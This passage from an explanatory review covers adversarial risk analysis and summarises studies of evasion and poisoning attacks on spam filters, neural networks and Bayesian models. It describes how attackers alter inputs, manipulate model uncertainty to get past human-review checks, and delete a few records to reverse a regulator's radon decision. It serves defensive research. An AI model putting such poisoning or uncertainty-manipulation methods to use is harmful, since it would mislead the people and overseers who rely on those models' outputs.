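Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial issues in reliability*, replaced this common-knowledge assumption with adversarial risk analysis (ARA) and illustrated it with acceptance sampling and life testing. In the acceptance sampling example, the manufacturer puts probability distributions on α₁, α₂ and the consumer's utilities, then simulates the consumer's decision to estimate how likely he is to accept after seeing d defects in n items. She uses these probabilities to compute her own expected utility for each n.

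In a numerical example of this method, the simulated consumer accepts with probability 0.40 after a single test that finds no defect, and with probability 0.22 if the item is defective. With seven items tested, the probability is 0.71 if none is defective and 0.45 if three are. The manufacturer's expected utility depends on the sample size as follows:

| Items tested | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
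|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 4.25 | 4.374 | 4.43 | 4.453 | 4.456 | 4.457 | 4.456 | 4.451 | 4.444 |

The best sample size is nine, but anything from seven to eleven is almost as good. The differences between eight, nine and ten are so small that simulation error could change their order. When the manufacturer knows the consumer's cutoff, one more item can determine whether the sale goes through, as the tenth did above. These abrupt changes mostly cancel out when she has to average over many possible consumers with different cutoffs, so she can't exploit them but also doesn't need to get the sample size exactly right.

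Soyer, Ruggeri and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial risk analysis framework for software release decision support*, extended the approach to a market with a rival seller. A software producer must choose a release date while a competitor prepares a similar product for the same buyer, who will purchase from at most one of them. If she releases early, she may reach the buyer first, but her product will be less tested, and bugs cost more to fix after release. Earlier game-theoretic models assumed common knowledge between the two producers. With ARA, she instead forecasts the competitor's release date.

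## Does this make learning systems more reliable?

A spam filter has to decide whether each message is spam or legitimate, and a spammer may have altered the message first. This is like the hypothesis test, with two classes in place of two hypotheses, except that the defender has to learn from training examples what each class looks like. The attacker also sees the message he is altering, so the defender needs a separate forecast of his changes for each message he might start from.

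The same reasoning applies to any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. In an evasion attack, someone alters the inputs to a trained system, as when a spammer adds harmless words to his messages to get past a filter. In a poisoning attack, he alters the data from which the system learns, for example by slipping mislabelled messages into the filter's training data.

If both kinds of error are equally bad and only spammers alter messages, the defender should label the message x′ as spam when

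p(spam) Σₓ p(x → x′ | x, spam) p(x | spam) > p(legitimate) p(x′ | legitimate)

The sum covers every message x that the spammer could have turned into x′, including x′ itself.

In an invented example, a filter looks only for the words "free" and "meeting", and 40% of all mail is spam. "Free" appears in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and "meeting" appears in 5% of spam and 40% of legitimate mail. The two words are independent within each class. Without tampering, a message with both words is spam with probability 0.40, so the filter lets it through. If spammers add "meeting" to half of the spam that contains only "free", the probability rises to 0.875 and the filter should block it.

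If the forecast is right, blocking these messages reduces the filter's errors on them from 16.8% of all mail to 2.4%. If nobody is tampering, blocking raises those errors from 1.6% to 2.4%. A wrong forecast therefore does much less harm here than in the long exponential series. The forecast can also be rough, because blocking is the better choice as long as spammers alter at least 3% of the spam that contains only "free".

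### The spam filter experiment

In *Adversarial classification* (2018), Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, including Ríos Insua and Ruggeri, tested this on real email. They used a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded which of 54 words each email contained. They trained on three quarters of the emails, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 100 random splits. A simulated spammer could add one word to each spam message in the test set. They compared their method with naive Bayes, a standard filter that treats words as independent within each class and ignores the attacker.

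With one added word, naive Bayes classified 76.1% of the test emails correctly and the adversarial filter 91.9%. Naive Bayes missed half of the spam, while the adversarial filter missed 17.7%. The adversarial filter wrongly blocked 1.9% of legitimate emails. The published table lists this rate as 68% for naive Bayes, but that must be a misprint, because a filter that blocked so much legitimate mail could not reach 76.1% accuracy. The other figures imply a rate of about 7%.

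Naveiro and colleagues then let the spammer add two words and included two more collections of mail. To save time, they used a version of their filter that samples half of the possible original messages.

| Collection | Words added | Accuracy of naive Bayes | Accuracy of the adversarial filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1 | 0.761 | 0.919 |
| Spambase | 2 | 0.724 | 0.904 |
| Enron-Spam | 2 | 0.534 | 0.824 |
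| Ling-Spam | 2 | 0.800 | 0.958 |

On Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam, naive Bayes missed every spam message. It was still 80% accurate on Ling-Spam because about five in six of those emails were legitimate, as the error rates imply. A filter that let everything through would have been about 83% accurate.

The adversarial filter had a considerable advantage in these tests because its forecast was centred on the simulated spammer's true gains and costs. It did even better on altered mail than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. Naveiro and colleagues explain that the filter's forecast had spammers altering nearly every message, so the filter gave little weight to a legitimate email's resemblance to unaltered spam. It could therefore let real spam through if spammers stopped altering it.

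They also tested a spammer whose beliefs about the filter differed from those the defender had assumed. The filter's accuracy stayed above 87% in every case. A game-theoretic version, which treated the spammer's beliefs as known, did about as well when he behaved as expected but worse when his behaviour was far from what was expected. This is direct evidence that modelling uncertainty about the attacker helps, although the test varied only one of his characteristics.

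The main practical limit was computing time. The filter has to simulate the spammer's decision for each message he might have started from, and if he can change any of the 54 words, there are 2⁵⁴ possible alterations, or about 18 quadrillion. Limiting the simulation to one or two added words makes the problem manageable. When the one-word filter sampled half of the possible original messages, it typically ran twice as fast, and its accuracy fell only to 90.5%. Sampling a tenth lowered accuracy to 84.1%, and the filter missed 37% of the spam.

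### Beyond two classes and a list of words

The filter needed a model of how words are distributed in each class, which many modern classifiers don't provide. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues removed this requirement in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, published in its final form in 2024, and also allowed for more than two classes. Their method uses a kind of simulation called approximate Bayesian computation. It generates plausible original inputs, simulates an attack on each, and keeps those whose altered versions come close to the input the defender received. It then classifies the originals it kept. The method can work with any classifier, but matches become rare when an input has many features, so the article adds a faster method that prepares the classifier during training.

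### A random channel from clean to altered inputs

In October 2025, Arce and colleagues put these defences into a more general framework. They represent the attack as a random channel p(x′|x,θ), the probability that a clean input x becomes the altered input x′ when the model has parameters θ. The channel depends on θ because an attacker may know the model and tailor changes to it. It can be simple random noise, a known attack with uncertain settings, a mixture of several attacks, or a second neural network that learns to produce attacks.

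The first defence works while the system is in use. The defender trains her model on clean data in the usual way. When x′ arrives, she averages the model's predictions over the clean inputs that might lie behind it:

p(y|x′) = ∫ p(y|x) p(x|x′) dx

Here y is the answer the model has to predict, and for simplicity the formula treats the model's parameters as known. This is the same averaging as in the hypothesis test.

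The second defence works during training. The defender imagines an attack on each training input and fits the model so that it gives the right label, on average, to the altered versions. The trained model makes predictions as quickly as an undefended one. Arce and colleagues prove that the two defences generally give different predictions, because the second assumes that the label depends on the altered input instead of the clean one. The second defence is a way to make the model robust without working out what the clean input was.

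Two well-known defences are limiting cases of the framework. In adversarial training, engineers train a model on the worst alteration they can find for each example, within a size limit. The framework's defence during training reduces to this if the channel always produces the worst alteration and the defender uses a single best estimate of the parameters. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The framework's defence when the model is in use reduces to this if the channel adds normal noise and the defender again uses a single estimate and considers every possible clean input equally plausible. That last assumption is plainly false for images, since most combinations of pixels look like static, but it makes the calculation easy.

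An earlier method, Bayesian Adversarial Learning, alternates between a learner who favours parameters with a low loss and an attacker who favours data with a high loss. Arce and colleagues prove that no single probability distribution can be consistent with both rules, so the method does not produce a true posterior. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) avoids this problem because all its probabilities represent the defender's beliefs.

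### How well the defences worked

Arce and colleagues tested their defences on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model was a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed set of values. The table shows results for two attacks of the same maximum size, one made in a single step and a stronger one refined over 50 steps. Log loss measures the quality of the model's probabilities, and lower is better.

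| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, 50 steps | Log loss, clean | Log loss, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Training on one-step attacks with added noise | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
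| Training against a learned attacker | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| In use, fixed model | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 10.18 | 10.71 |
| In use, updated with each input | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |

The 14% for adversarial training is weak evidence against that method, because Arce and colleagues trained this baseline only on one-step attacks, and engineers commonly train on stronger ones. The fairest comparison is with the next row, where the training attack also takes a single step but includes random noise. Accuracy against the 50-step attack rises from 14% to 67%, which supports their claim that a random attacker is more useful in training than a fixed one. The mixture did better still, but it included some of the attack types used in the test.

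The probabilities are a more serious concern. A model that gave each of the ten digits a probability of 10% would have a log loss of 2.30, and every defence in the table did worse than that under the 50-step attack. The defence in use with a fixed model did much worse even on clean images. Its most probable digit was usually right, but it could be extremely confident when it was wrong. A defender who uses these probabilities to compute an expected loss could make very poor decisions even with an accuracy of 77%.

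Arce and colleagues also tested numerical predictions. On a wine dataset with quality scores from 3 to 8, the strongest attack raised the undefended model's typical error from 0.75 to about 22. Training against a learned attacker kept the error under that attack to 0.96, but raised the error on clean data slightly, to 0.79. On a dataset of heating loads in buildings, existing defences had smaller errors than the mixture under the strongest attack, about 3.2 compared with 4.7, but larger errors on clean data, about 2.9 compared with 2.3.

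Some of these weaknesses come from approximations. The defence in use needs a distribution of clean inputs, and Arce and colleagues substitute the training examples, so the defender must store the whole training set and compare each new input with every example in it. She must also calculate how likely the attack was to turn each example into the input she sees, but many realistic attacks have no formula for this. Arce and colleagues say such simplifications blur the predictions and lower accuracy on clean data.

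The training defence approximates the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which is easier to optimise. Suppose two attacks are equally likely, and the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The exact formula gives log 0.5, or −0.69, while the approximation gives −1.20. The approximation penalises a model more for failing badly against one attack, so it moves the defence partway back towards worst-case training.

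### Bayesian models are vulnerable too

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, show that an attacker can manipulate both a model's prediction and its uncertainty, so the uncertainty may not reveal that an input has been altered. In their housing example, the attacker wanted the model to predict twice the average price. A small alteration reduced the typical distance from this target from 2.27 to 0.36, and a larger one to 0.025. Predictions for heating loads were harder to move, and the larger alteration reduced the distance only from 5.96 to 3.52.

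In another example, a winery slightly misreports a wine's measurements to a rating agency. This raises the agency's modeled probability that the wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from almost zero to more than 90%.

The attacks on uncertainty undermine a common safeguard, which is to have a person check the cases where a model is uncertain. A model trained on digits is normally less certain about pictures of letters. Small alterations made the model unsure about real digits, and somewhat larger ones made it more confident about letters, until its uncertainty hardly separated the two. The October 2025 framework includes a similar test with digits and pictures of clothing, in which the defender discards the more uncertain half of the images. At every attack strength, training on a mixture of attacks or against a learned attacker gave better accuracy on the remaining images than the defences in use.

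Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the model completely, including its prior and posterior. This is a strong assumption, but relaxing it didn't always help the defender. In the winery example, the attacker wanted to raise the wine's estimated value from about 1.4 to 3. He did almost as well without knowing the structure of the agency's network. With only a third of the training data, he missed the target by 0.73. When he knew only the seven least informative of the eleven measurements, he missed it by 1.36 and so achieved little.

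### Removing a few records

Poisoning attacks can succeed without any false records. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) study an attacker who can only delete or duplicate observations in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*. Ríos Insua was not an author, but the paper builds partly on his work.

One experiment uses 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. In the full data, frequently flooded sites appear to contain more zinc, with an estimated effect of 0.42 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.66). After the attacker deletes 20 samples, the estimate falls to 0.05 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.30). A regulator who saw only the remaining samples would have little reason to restrict building on flood-prone land.

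In another experiment, the attacker targets a decision directly. A regulator uses radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work to reduce its radon level. The work costs 2,000, and the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so she should order it. By deleting the data from seven homes, all in other counties, the attacker lowers the estimated health cost to 1,976 and reverses her decision. These deletions affect the Lake County estimate because the model uses data from all the counties to improve its estimate for each one.

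Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas chose Lake County because the decision there was close. The attack changed the estimated health cost by just under 10%, which would not have reversed a decision with a wide margin. Their attacker also knows all the data, the model and the regulator's utilities. Still, the attack deleted only seven homes, less than 1% of the data, and checking the remaining 912 records for errors would not reveal it. Before acting on a conclusion, an honest analyst could use the same calculation to find out how few deletions would change it.

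Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas point out that the existing Bayesian defences deal only with evasion. Extending them to poisoning looks difficult, because there are about 10¹⁷ ways to remove seven homes from a file of 919, and a defender who receives the shortened file doesn't know what the missing records contained.

### From small models to deployed systems

In talks in 2026, Ríos Insua argued that the risks of deploying machine learning at scale are poorly understood and that the field relies too heavily on game theory. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues had already observed in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that most work in the field builds on game-theoretic models. The spam experiment gives some support to his criticism of this reliance, since the filter that allowed for uncertainty performed better against an unexpected attacker. The attacks on Bayesian models support his point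 about risks, because they exposed weaknesses that ordinary accuracy tests would have missed.

The experiments cover word-based spam filters, regression models, neural networks for small images and other systems much smaller than the ones he is worried about. The network that Arce and colleagues defended on MNIST has only two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and their networks for numerical predictions have two layers of 16 neurons. They mention large language models as part of the motivation for both of their 2025 papers, but none of the experiments described here tests one. The defence that runs while a model is in use would be especially hard to scale up to a large language model, because it has to search the training data again for every input.
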